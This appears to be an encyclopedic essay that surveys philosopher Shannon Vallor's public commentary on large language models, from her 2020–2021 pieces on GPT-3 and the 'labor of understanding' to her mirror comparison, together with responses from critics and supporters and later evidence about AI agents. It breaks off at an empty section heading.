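# Shannon Vallor's Noema essays and public commentary on large language models

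## Who Shannon Vallor is and the dispute she joined

Shannon Vallor is a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh. Since 2020 she has written and spoken for a general audience about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. She denies that they think or understand. Her 2021 essay in the magazine Noema was about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced the year before. In lectures, interviews and a 2024 book, she compares such models to mirrors. In a second Noema essay, also from 2024, she attacks talk of "superhuman" AI.

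Vallor's work mixes predictions with claims about what words mean. If a philosopher predicts that a system of a certain design will fail at a task, anyone can check by giving the task to a newer system. A claim about what "understanding" or "thinking" means is harder to check, because people who disagree about the word will also disagree about what a test score shows. A philosopher can be wrong about what the machines will do but right about what the word means, or vice versa.

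### From Santa Clara to Google to Edinburgh

Vallor received her doctorate from Boston College in 2001. Her University of Edinburgh profile lists her past interests as philosophy of mind and language and classical phenomenology, the study of experience as people live it. According to the Carnegie Council (2022), in 2003 she became a professor at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit institution in Silicon Valley.

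Vallor turned to technology in 2006, when, according to Edinburgh Innovations' *Professor Shannon Vallor*, she decided to teach a course on technology and ethics. Discussing what social media and smartphones were doing to her students' sense of identity "electrified" the class. She wrote a paper on social media and Aristotle's virtues, took it to a conference in the Netherlands, found a community of philosophers of technology there and dropped her earlier research plans. Aristotle was relevant because he held virtues to be habits. People become honest or patient by repeatedly doing honest or patient things, so a device that changes what they practise can change their character. Her 2016 book *Technology and the Virtues* grew out of this interest, and in *About Me* she still describes her subject as "how new technologies reshape human character".

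Vallor began working with Google in July 2018. According to Google Research's *Shannon Vallor* page, she first helped the company's cloud business put its AI Principles into practice through review processes. That December she also became a visiting researcher with Google's Responsible Innovation team, and developed ethics workshops and training for staff. She worked there half-time until 2020, when she moved to Edinburgh as the first holder of the Baillie Gifford Chair in the Ethics of Data and Artificial Intelligence. She founded the Centre for Technomoral Futures there and now co-directs both the Centre and BRAID, a six-year, £15.9 million programme that brings arts and humanities research into work on responsible AI.

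In an interview for Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church's *The Future's Not Written* (2025), Vallor said that working with industry developers from 2018 to 2020, during her time at Google, made her realise that the next wave of tools, language models and chatbots, would pose "huge new challenges for humanity". She gave a similar date to Clegg (2024), in *Shannon Vallor*, saying that about five years earlier she had started thinking about systems trained on large volumes of human-generated data, and that she was already writing her book when large language models arose. These are later recollections, but Google's page, which describes her work there in the present tense, supports the timing because it already names *The AI Mirror* as a book in progress.

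In the interviews, Vallor says she noticed the kind of data these programs use. They reproduce patterns in people's speech, writing and decisions, and she worried about what that would do to the people using them. She names no particular system or experiment that changed her mind and reveals no technical secrets from inside Google, so her case about machine understanding has to rest on her arguments.

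### How a language model works

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training improves these probabilities. For each word in a passage, the model incurs a penalty that depends on the probability p it gave to the word that actually followed. The usual penalty is −log p. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the penalty. Training repeats this process across hundreds of billions of words, without anyone entering the rules of grammar or facts such as the capital of France by hand.

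The program writes by picking one of the likely next words, adding it to the text and running again on the longer text. The choice is slightly random, so the output isn't the same each time.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its general type. They trained it largely on web text and books. It could process 2,048 word-pieces at once. Text outside that window had no effect on its output, and nothing carried over between conversations unless someone pasted it in.

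GPT-3 was interesting less for its fluency than for how people could give it a new task. The usual method had been fine-tuning, which meant collecting thousands of labelled examples of a task and training the model further on them. With GPT-3, a user could write the examples into the prompt instead. Given a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by an English sentence without one, the model would continue in French. Its parameters did not change. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several dozen. The last score was a record among systems that had to answer without looking anything up, including fine-tuned ones. GPT-3 did much worse at some other tasks, including judging whether one statement follows from another.

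Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that left open whether picking up a task from the prompt is really learning. The model might be working out a new task on the spot, or it might be recognising one it had met in training. They also searched for test questions that had leaked into the training text. The leak made little difference to most test scores, though it may have inflated a few.

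Systems in 2026 still produce text piece by piece, but developers have added further training and tools. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers or actions, and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well, for instance because a program ran or a sum came out right. After this training, "it predicts the next word" still describes how the model produces text, but no longer describes everything it was trained to do. With tools, the model writes a command, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model uses for its next step. By running in a loop and saving notes to files, such a system can work on a long task without a person's input at each step.

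One example from philosophy is Pensatura, a prototype that Clay (2026) describes in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* and is building with Caleb Ontiveros. It coordinates many AI tasks that look into sources, develop arguments and examine objections, and it keeps the results so that later inquiries can use or challenge them. For arguments in formal notation, it uses Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true, which is where most philosophical arguments run into problems. Still, a system that stores its earlier reasoning and builds on it is different in kind from GPT-3, which could process only 2,048 word-pieces at a time, and an argument about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

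### Nine philosophers on GPT-3

On 30 July 2020 Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession, published *Philosophers On GPT-3*, nine short responses to the new model by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. The contributors were broadly impressed by the model's output but disagreed about what it showed.

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University, saw "hints of general intelligence" in GPT-3. One of his examples was a letter puzzle that asks what iijjkk should change to if abc changes to abd. When he was a graduate student, his colleague Melanie Mitchell had spent years writing a program called Copycat to solve such puzzles. Mitchell had now tried them on GPT-3, which did reasonably well, answering iijjll for instance, though nobody had prepared it for the task and Copycat was still better. Chalmers was fascinated by the thought that there could be a mindless route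 to artificial general intelligence. He reasoned that training on text is only statistics, but doing the statistics really well takes some general abilities, so the training produces them.

Chalmers granted GPT-3 a weak form of intelligence, if intelligence is measured by behaviour, and left open whether it was conscious. He called understanding "the big question" and did not conclude that GPT-3 understood anything. It did many things that would require understanding in a human being, but it never connected its words to perception or action. He guessed that developers might combine language models with other mechanisms that made up for this. They have since done so, and current models take in images and operate software. Whether an image file supplies the connection he found missing depends on what one thinks perception contributes to understanding. He expected such questions to break up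 the concept of understanding itself.

On the performance view of understanding, one need not wait for that, because a system understands a subject to the extent that it reliably solves the relevant problems. The view's best-known ancestor is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge exchanges text with hidden partners and tries to pick out the machine. Carlos Montemayor of San Francisco State University expressed the intuition behind Turing's test by asking why a machine that answers accurately, and not by luck, should be "no more intelligent than a toaster". Montemayor also thought that real communication takes shared attention and trust, which GPT-3 lacked. On the performance view, people can measure how much a machine understands, as an examiner does with a student. But a student who has memorised the answers also passes the exam, so a fair test of reliability needs problems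 that the model cannot have met before.

Justin Khoo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would not have accepted even a perfect score. He wrote that bots speak only as parrots do, without intending to share a thought or knowing what their words express. In the discussion below the symposium, he said that he accepts a version of the Chinese Room, an argument that philosophers have disputed since 1980 and that GPT-3 did not settle. In John Searle's thought experiment, a man who does not know Chinese gives fluent written answers in it by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. The standard reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that any understanding belongs to the whole system.

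Henry Shevlin, then at the University of Cambridge, focused on how people react to these systems. He had used GPT-3 to generate a mock interview with the dead novelist Terry Pratchett, and within minutes it produced the words "Please help me. I'm scared." Shevlin was sure that GPT-3 had no mind in any meaningful sense, but he still felt "a twinge of obligation," and knowing how it worked did not make the feeling go away. He expected people to form lasting attachments to such systems, and perhaps even to demand rights for them. If a philosopher who knows better reacts like this, the sense of talking to someone is poor evidence that someone is there. Shevlin added that the outputs people shared online were the striking ones, picked from many. None of this counts against the performance view when the test is a good one, such as whether a program runs, because sympathy can't change the result.

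Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI and a co-author of the GPT-3 paper, wrote that it is hard to say whether GPT-3 understands language without a more precise account of understanding and some way to tell the models that have it from those that don't. She asked whether a model must be able to refer to things in the world and whether it needs data other than text. She also asked for predictions, above all of simple tasks that people find easy and models would fail. Her own experiments show why she asked for both. She invented a language, Roish, which the model could hardly have met before, and GPT-3 picked up its rule from the prompt. That is a success by the performance standard, but she could not say whether the model had generalised or had only combined things it had already seen, and she had begun to doubt that the two are easy to tell apart. She also found that GPT-3 had no stable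 beliefs. It praised science when continuing an opening line from "Sarah", who likes science, and criticised it when continuing one from "Bob", who thinks science is nonsense.

In a long comment under the symposium, a reader suggested looking inside the model. The reader pointed out that GPT-3 predicts the next word by building dozens of internal representations of each word in its input and of how the words relate across a whole document, so calling this "just statistics" leaves out a lot. Critics had dismissed image-recognition networks in similar terms until neuroscientists looked inside them and found that their middle layers resemble stages of visual processing in the primate brain. The reader admitted that nobody yet knew whether anything similar holds for language.

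Six years of better performance have not persuaded philosophers of the performance view. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) reports a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues, in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised philosophical responses and gave interviews about generative AI. As the scholars came to recognise the systems' formal competence, they drew a sharper line around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned what had mattered all along, or they may have changed their criteria to exclude the systems. A sample of 16 is too small to choose between these interpretations with confidence.

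Vallor was also among the nine, and she argued there that understanding is a lifelong labor and no single performance, an idea she developed in Noema the following February. Noema's *Shannon Vallor* page dates both of her essays for the magazine. Her main public texts and talks on language models are these:

- 30 July 2020: "GPT-3 and the Missing Labor of Understanding", her piece in the Daily Nous symposium.
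- 2 February 2021: *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, in Noema, on GPT-3 and what it lacks.
- 1 April 2023: a talk on "The AI Mirror", listed on Charlotte SHOUT!'s *Shannon Vallor* page, a year before the book.
- 23 May 2024: the Noema essay on "superhuman" AI.
- 2024: *The AI Mirror*, from Oxford University Press.
- 23 October 2024: her inaugural lecture in Edinburgh, "In a Mirror, Dimly". Vallor (2025), in *In a Mirror, Dimly*, published an article under the same title in the *Journal of Media Ethics*.
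- 16 and 28 September 2025: lectures on the mirror comparison in Prague, hosted by the ethics centre CETE-P, and in New York, covered by Ferguson (2025) for the Presbyterian News Service.
- 25 April 2026: a public conversation, the Green European Foundation's *Shaping AI, Shaping Ourselves*.

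## The 2021 essay on GPT-3 and the labor of understanding

Vallor begins "The Thoughts the Civilized Keep" with a 1911 remark by the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead that civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. He had mathematics in mind, where someone who knows the rules of algebra can solve an equation without working out why the rules hold, and so has attention left for harder problems.

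In Noema, Vallor mostly agrees with him. She remembers the panic about pocket calculators in schools, and she thinks that unthinking machines have helped people stretch their abilities. But she asks what happens when such machines can also come up with scientific hypotheses and test them, and then move into policy, politics and art. People would need some reason to go on thinking. She complains that researchers work hard to explain how thought works but rarely ask what it is good for.

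### What GPT-3 lacked, according to Vallor

Vallor argues that thinking serves understanding, which "is not an act but a labor". People carry it out with one another over a lifetime, building and repairing the connections that hold a shared world together. Two parents do this kind of work when they settle what a fair share of the housework is, and again when they revisit the question after a second child arrives. Vallor rejects the performance view of understanding because she says it mistakes an effect for its cause, since solving problems is one of the things understanding lets people do.

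Vallor argues that GPT-3 understood nothing, and she treats its mistakes as signs of no understanding rather than poor understanding. In the labor of understanding, what someone worked out yesterday limits what they can say today. GPT-3 produced each answer afresh from the same fixed parameters, so its earlier answers did not limit its later ones, and it could take no part in that labor.

She supports this with four examples:

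- **The essay.** The philosopher Raphaël Millière had prompted GPT-3 to write about whether AI can be conscious, and the text kept reversing its position. A person writing such an essay has to find a view that will stand up to their other beliefs and to other people's questions. GPT-3, Vallor says, only imitated the type of behavior called "writing an essay about AI consciousness".
- **The broken window.** In a story about a broken window, GPT-3 could not keep causes and effects in order. Vallor does not quote the story.
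- **The catapult.** GPT-3 arrives at its results like someone whom a catapult has flung onto the side of Mount Everest.
- **The lullaby.** A songbird can mimic a human lullaby. A new father may sing, out of tune, a version of the one his mother sang to him. Only the father knows what a lullaby means to people.

The essay and the window story are examples of bad output, so a better model could undermine them. Vallor's points about the lullaby and the catapult don't depend on a bad result, since the bird may well sing better than the father and the person really is on the mountain.

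Other critics had found similar errors. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, gave GPT-3 a story in which a thirsty person pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." When they rewrote the story as a long multiple-choice question, GPT-3 correctly called the mixture safe. They took this as proof that nobody could know in advance which wording would produce a correct answer.

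Marcus and Davis published the full list of 157 tests as *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. GPT-3 succeeded on 71, failed 70 and gave flawed answers to 16. They call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had chosen the tests to be hard and thrown out any that a game running on a version of GPT-3 answered sensibly. The tests show that GPT-3 was unreliable, but not that it had no understanding at all, since an unreliable student may still understand something.

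### The extremists

Vallor compares online extremist communities to a conversation among several copies of GPT-3, because their members repeat set phrases, contradict themselves and can't tell fact from fantasy. She blames the wider decline on governments that cut funding for education, culture and democratic institutions, which help people do the labor of understanding. As machines become more dependable and public debate gets worse, she expects people to be tempted to hand decisions to the machines.

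The example of extremists causes trouble for Vallor's definition of understanding. Extremists have lifelong histories, and they work hard to build and defend a shared world. If understanding were just shared world-building, they would have plenty of it. Vallor says that they lose the ability to share an understanding of "the real world" with outsiders, so the labor of understanding must also take account of facts and of people who disagree. That is reasonable, but one can test whether a machine or a person can tell facts from fantasies.

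### What changed between 2020 and 2021

Much of the Noema text comes from the piece Vallor wrote six months earlier for the symposium by Zimmermann and colleagues. She made some changes that affect what anyone can test.

In 2020 she wrote that the labor of understanding does work "without which intelligence fails", in precisely the ways that GPT-3 failed. She added that "its next, more powerful version" would fail too, and that GPT-3 "turned up to eleven" would still not be built for that work. She allowed that something other than animal mechanisms could do it in principle. In a note she compared her view with Harry Collins and Martin Kusch's distinction between actions that consist in a particular form of behavior, such as marching, and actions that can take very different forms because what matters is their meaning in a social setting.

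The Noema version leaves out the prediction about the next model. It also adds two words, so that understanding is now a component of "human" intelligence, and without it "our" intelligence fails. A machine that succeeded without the labor of understanding would refute the 2020 sentence but not the 2021 one. Vallor expects such machines, writing that "more stable, adaptable and robust forms of unthinking intelligence" will gradually replace GPT-3's unreliable performance. The Noema version also drops the remark about non-animal mechanisms, but Vallor still says that the gap does not lie in silicon, and she imagines that machines might one day join people in understanding.

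The 2020 prediction held up fairly well for a while. Marcus and Davis had asked GPT-3 what would happen to toy soldiers if someone broke the glass bottle that held them, and got the answer that they would be angry. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) records the June 2022 version's answer, that the soldiers would probably break too. This was at least the right kind of answer, though the testers still marked it as flawed. In April 2023 ChatGPT generated the claim that Vallor had a doctorate from Berkeley, where she never studied. As Alberto Romero recounts in his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, she thought the model had replaced her unusual career with a more likely one.

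The blogger Scott Alexander made the opposite forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he recalls his guess that a slightly better language model would fix most of the similar mistakes that image generators made, which he thought were a matter of size. A reader, Vitor, blamed the design instead, replying that the mistakes came from the lack of an internal model of the world and that language models had the same problem. Vallor's view in her 2020 text matches Vitor's.

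### Four readers

Noema's editor-in-chief, Nathan Gardels, endorsed the essay the same week in *AI Makes Us Less Intelligent And More Artificial*. He linked it to recent rulings by Facebook's oversight board, which had overruled the company in four of five cases of removed posts. Facebook had taken down a post that quoted the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels to criticise Donald Trump, and an algorithm had mistaken a breast cancer awareness image for pornography. Gardels also applied Vallor's remarks on extremists to the rioters who had just stormed the US Capitol.

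The Facebook cases show that the company missed the context. A better classifier might not miss it, so the cases don't show whether any classifier could understand. Gardels also goes further than Vallor. He calls the labor of understanding "uniquely human" and the awareness behind it "unprogrammable", whereas she describes understanding as something people share with other beings and doesn't rule out that machines will achieve it. He blames digital technology for training people to think like algorithms, while she puts more weight on neglected institutions.

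Romero and the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes responded to the 2020 wording. Romero wrote, "Love this framing." Critics usually said that language models lack a model of the world or access to meaning. Romero thought those arguments were also true, but found it refreshing to think of understanding as something people do every day.

Downes liked the framing too but rejected the conclusion. In *Understanding is not an act but a Labor* (2023), he called Vallor's essay another a priori argument about what AI can't do. He wrote that GPT-3's lack of memory was a design choice and that people had already built versions with memory. He also thought she had ignored where the model came from. A finished model is a snapshot of a long training history, so her argument is like saying "this book cannot learn", which is true but irrelevant, "given what produced it".

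Downes mistakenly says the missing memory is what people call few-shot learning. That term refers to giving the model examples in the prompt, which a system with memory can also do. But his main point is still good. People with severe amnesia can't form new lasting memories, yet they can follow a conversation because they learned their language earlier. If that history is enough for them, Vallor needs to explain why training doesn't count.

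The Noema version contains the start of an answer, because Vallor adds the words "in the world" to her claim that GPT-3 has no history or trajectory. She does not give a full reply in the essay, but one could reconstruct it as follows. During training, GPT-3 adjusted its parameters to fit text that other people had written. It never did anything that could go wrong in the world, and nobody held it to what it had said, whereas a person with amnesia spent years acting in the world and being held to their words. This reply works fairly well for GPT-3 but less well for models that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to operate software, since their actions have consequences, at least inside the computer.

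The blogger Idiomdrottning was harsher in *Re: The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, agreeing that GPT-3 understood nothing and calling it a glorified cut-up machine, but describing Vallor's argument for this as "100% empty semantics". According to Idiomdrottning, Vallor switches between two meanings of "labor": effort, and a process that takes time. If she means a process, GPT-3 went through one in training, and nobody has to repeat it each time the program starts. If she means effort, she has to explain what trying means for a machine, and the blogger isn't sure what it means even for people. Idiomdrottning suspects that fear drives the argument, and calls it a "humanity of the gaps", after the habit of using God to explain whatever science has not explained yet.

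The complaint about the word is fair. Vallor writes that GPT-3 "did not need to struggle", which sounds like effort, and elsewhere she stresses history, which sounds like process. But "empty" is too strong, because she also says that people do this labor together and that the connections they make have to hold up under other people's questions. She doesn't say how anyone would check whether a machine meets those conditions.

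### The case that statistics are enough

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had been testing Google's chatbot LaMDA, made a more developed case for the other side in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022). He claims that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense", which is the performance view. He argues that anyone who says a model that passes every test has only fake understanding should explain how to tell the fake from the real thing. Until somebody can, he would drop the idea of fake understanding.

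One of his tests resembles Vallor's broken window. He told LaMDA he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", then asked what broke. LaMDA said the bottle. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA said the violin. Grammar alone doesn't settle what "it" refers to in these sentences, and he was confident that no web page described these accidents. But he chose the dialogues himself, and admits that other answers were off-target or made no sense.

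Agüera y Arcas never mentions Vallor and argues mainly against people who say that machine learning is "just statistics" or that intelligence needs a body. Like her, he thinks that intelligence is social, and he writes that consistent words and actions build a shared reality and create trust. He grants that LaMDA has no memory of a life but doesn't discuss her claim that understanding requires such a history, so he answers only part of her argument.

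He also explains the contradictions differently from Vallor, who attributed the same kind of failure to the missing labor of understanding. LaMDA produced its words one after another with no chance to revise them. Longer arguments, he wrote, would need criticism, inner dialogue and revision, which language models did not yet have. His explanation suggests a fix, which developers have since made. Current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and agents can check their work and try again.

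### The same failures in 2026

GPT-3 lost its thread within a single essay, but AI agents now work for hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. An agent that changed its mind every few steps could not finish many tasks of that length. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents passed 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models.

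The 46% figure means the agents did not manage most of these tasks alone. They needed more human help on longer tasks. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a different measure called the time horizon. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR released an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week (2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

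Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The recent gains lie in the harder range, so this doesn't make them look smaller.

None of these figures directly measures contradictions or confused causes. But it is hard to see how a system as bad at both as GPT-3 could do a week's programming, or write the long mathematical proofs that AI systems now produce, where one contradiction invalidates the proof. So these two failures have become much rarer, at least in work where someone can check the result. The third failure on Vallor's list, that GPT-3 could not tell reliable scholarship from racist fantasies, is harder to judge, because a company can train a model to avoid racist text without making it any better at weighing sources.

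Philosophical essays are harder to check, and the evidence there is less favourable to the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. These results suggest that the models' judgment lags behind their ability to complete tasks. They don't show that current models still reverse themselves as GPT-3 did, because judging an argument is different from sticking to one.

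Memory bears more directly on Vallor's argument, because she wrote that GPT-3's efforts were "untethered" to its previous ones. An agent that saves notes and reads them later is tethered to them, since an earlier decision can rule out a later plan, but its parameters normally stay the same. In Sentience Institute's *Raphaël Millière on large language models* (2023), Millière said that a more human-like system would learn all the time by trying things out in the world, as babies do. An agent that tries a fix, reads the error message and writes down what went wrong does some of this, but the lesson is stored in a file. That is enough if a history matters because earlier commitments should constrain later ones, but probably not if it matters because experience should change whoever has it.

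### Whether the definition survives

In the 2020 version, Vallor argued that intelligence without the labor of understanding fails in the ways that GPT-3 failed. Systems built on language models now mostly avoid those failures. This is a problem for the argument, because either the systems do the labor or intelligence doesn't require it. Vallor could still say that her prediction was about a larger GPT-3, and that reinforcement learning, tools and memory have produced something else. That is a fair reading of "turned up to eleven", but it implies that engineers could remove the barrier, which is close to what Downes said.

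The 2021 version can still hold, because it is about human intelligence and expects the machines to improve. A defence of Vallor, again a reconstruction, could be that an agent that finishes a week's work has reached the mountain by a better catapult, and that people chose the goal and will decide what the result means. OpenAI said in the post that Fortune covered that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. On this view, the research group has the understanding, and the agent is one of its instruments.

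I don't think pointing out who sets the goals is enough. Junior employees also work towards goals others chose, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand their work. The defence needs something else that the employee has and the agent lacks, such as a life outside the task or a stake in how things turn out. Vallor's lullaby suggests what it might be.

The lullaby example is persuasive because a lullaby gets much of its meaning from families and childhood. The same is true of promises, insults and jokes. The argument is less clear for a program that crashes, because someone can find and explain the fault without having inherited any particular tradition. Vallor could answer that programming is a shared human achievement, much as she describes vaccines and space stations as legacies of past labors of understanding. But even if that labor produced the knowledge, it doesn't follow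 that everyone who has the knowledge must have taken part in the labor.

Even for shared practices, the definition leaves the case of agents open. An agent might work on a software project for months, reading the team's past decisions, repairing other people's code, accepting corrections and making changes that others must work around. Much of Vallor's description of the labor fits this, including building, repairing and answering to other people. She may still not consider it real participation. Both texts allow that a machine could participate, but neither specifies what would count as participation. Vallor's account does not yet provide the test for understanding that Askell had asked for.

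## The comparison of language models to mirrors

In her inaugural lecture in Edinburgh on 23 October 2024, Vallor denied that language models think. She called them mirrors and said that the intelligence people see in them is a reflection of their own. She told the audience about a physicist who had heard an earlier talk and concluded that the comparison was literal, because language models work as mirrors and happen to be made of mathematics. Vallor was still using the comparison in September 2025, a year after the first reasoning models came out, when she told Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church that even the most powerful models were "just mirrors made of math".

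### How the comparison works

In the lecture, Vallor compares a glass mirror's polished surface to the learning algorithm and the model it produces, the light to data, and the image to the output. To explain training, she asks her audience to imagine glass that changes slightly wherever light falls on it, so that it reflects better the more light it receives. The light that shapes a language model is the text people have written. After training, a user's prompt is new light on the finished surface, and the answer is the image it reflects.

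Vallor compares language models to mirrors and argues that "a reflection of a mind is not a mind". She gives the examples of a bathroom mirror, which nobody thinks puts a second face in the room, and a flame, whose reflection doesn't burn.

Vallor says the comparison fits machine learning on large volumes of human data better than it fits other kinds of AI. When a listener objected that mirrors are flat and visual, she replied that it takes only a little stretching to imagine a mirror for sound, text and code.

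The comparison carries four separate claims, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

One of Vallor's claims is that there is no thinking behind a language model's output. She cites Google's search tool, which told people to eat a rock a day and to glue the cheese to their pizza, and the chatbot Grok, which made up a story about New York's mayor sending police into the subway to shoot an earthquake. She is glad of such errors because they break the illusion of thinking, but she adds that there is no more thinking when the output is right. Her use of evidence is lopsided, because it is hard to see why errors should count against thinking if correct answers don't count in favor of it.

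She also claims that models reproduce and distort the biases in their data. When asked for a picture of a CEO, the image generator Stable Diffusion showed only men. Anyone can check for this kind of bias by counting the faces, whatever they believe about whether models think. On the Edinburgh Futures Institute podcast *Futures Conversations*, she calls AI a "partial and distorted mirror" because the digitised writing it is trained on comes mostly from wealthy men in the global north. One of her examples fits the comparison badly, though. Google adjusted an image generator to correct such biases, and it then drew racially diverse Nazis. That distortion came from Google's correction, so the data alone doesn't determine the image.

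Vallor's boldest claim is that language models point backward. She says they have only the patterns in existing data and "can't actually think their way out of a paper bag" unless they have already seen its shape. When she asked the latest GPT model what kinds of stories had not yet been written, it suggested variations on familiar themes. When asked for art styles that nobody had invented, language models offered bio-sculpture and multi-sensory art, which already exist. Developers can make the output more random, but in her view this only draws more widely on the same past. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers this argument decisive because it locates the ethical problem of AI in time.

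Finally, Vallor claims that models make up their explanations afterwards. Using the catapult metaphor from her 2021 essay, she says that a model catapulted to the summit that then has to describe the climb will produce a plausible route it never took.

### The interview with Philip Ball

In December 2024 the science writer Philip Ball interviewed Vallor for Nautilus. He agreed with much of her book but asked about the newest systems. OpenAI's o1 was said to reason through a series of steps, which the company did not disclose. AI systems also had some features of minds, such as memory and learning. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the complexity theorist David Krakauer had suggested that such systems might be an unfamiliar kind of mind.

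Vallor was "quite skeptical". She said she was not opposed in principle to the idea that people might build machine minds, and that Mitchell and Krakauer's approach might suit some future system, but she didn't think anyone was building a machine mind now. For her, thinking is a particular set of experiences, and thinking without experience is like water without hydrogen. She described the so-called concepts in a language model as statistical associations laid out in a mathematical space. They help the model find a solution faster than a random search would, "but that's not how we think".

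Ball then pointed to convincing prose and to music that fools some listeners. Vallor answered that a mirror image can dance, but that it shows the performance without the inner experience.

Both answers depend on her definition of thinking. If thinking requires experience, no poem or proof can establish that a machine thinks, and Vallor didn't need to answer the case of o1 separately. Mitchell and Krakauer's suggestion is harder to set aside by definition, because they had already granted that the minds in question would be unlike human ones. To rule out such minds, Vallor needs a reason why every mind must have experience, and the comparison with water only restates the claim that every mind must.

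She was sharper about Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on the techniques behind these models. Hinton had said that "we understand language in much the same way as these large language models". He believes that the models develop some sense of what words mean, and he has compared training one to bringing up a "supernaturally precocious child". Vallor said he was "so far out over his skis". She says that brains and machine-learning models are only superficially alike, and she sees every reason to think that the physical difference matters. She also says that Hinton reduces feeling to behaviour before suggesting that a model can have feelings.

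A physical difference alone doesn't settle much, since a calculator and a clerk can both add, though they do it very differently. Vallor has a stronger case about feelings, where the inner experience is arguably all that matters. Her larger worry is that people will accept Hinton's comparison and think less of themselves. She says that after her talks someone regularly tells her she is right about the machines, but that people are only predictive machines too.

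Some readers find her position dated. Bernstein (2025), in *The AI Mirror*, writes that he held much the same view in 2024 but that nobody can now defend it without a kind of vitalism, the belief that living things have some special ingredient. One of his reasons is how well Claude Sonnet 4.5 discusses cooking. The charge isn't quite fair to Vallor, who accepts that machines might one day have minds. But it does point to a gap in her position, because she hasn't said what a machine would need to have experience.

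### Hudson's objections and a related view

In *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, the philosopher Robert Hudson (2025) objects mainly to Vallor's claims about reasons. She borrows Wilfrid Sellars's idea of a "space of reasons", in which people justify their beliefs to one another. In her book she argues that nobody can negotiate with AI in that space because its workings are opaque, even to itself. Hudson replies that Sellars required only that speakers be able to justify what they say, which sounds like something language models can do. He also brings up ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist, and asks what more the space of reasons could require than making people feel heard and understood.

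It surely requires more than that. ELIZA worked largely by turning its users' own sentences into questions, so it was about as pure a mirror as anyone has programmed, and it could not defend any claim. Hudson's point about justification is much better, because people can't inspect their own neurons either, yet others still accept or dispute their reasons.

Hudson also places language models in a tradition of machines that learn from feedback, going back to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. Such programs solve problems without anyone telling them exactly how, which Hudson compares to the way natural selection modifies organisms without a designer. They can find moves that their makers never showed them. This has become the most serious objection to the mirror comparison, though Hudson doesn't develop it into one.

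In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) share Vallor's view that people should stop treating language models as agents, but they argue for it by comparing the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses a huge amount of information about who makes and wants what into one number, which buyers can use without knowing the details. A language model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing, through a machine, on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

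Their case rests on what intelligent agents do rather than on experience. Such agents, they write, perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set new goals. In 2025 they thought that large models were fundamentally different and that making them bigger would not change this, though they saw no reason in principle why an artificial system could not do these things. Their version of the argument is easier to test than Vallor's, and AI agents that correct their own mistakes already do some of what they describe.

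Farrell and colleagues also disagree with Vallor about what the models are good for. She said in New Humanist (2024) that AI "can't draw us the map" of the future. They suggest using large models as maps of uncharted territory, because a system that summarises so many people's work may reveal connections that no one person could see. But they share her worry about sameness. A model built to be right on average will be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones.

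### New mathematics

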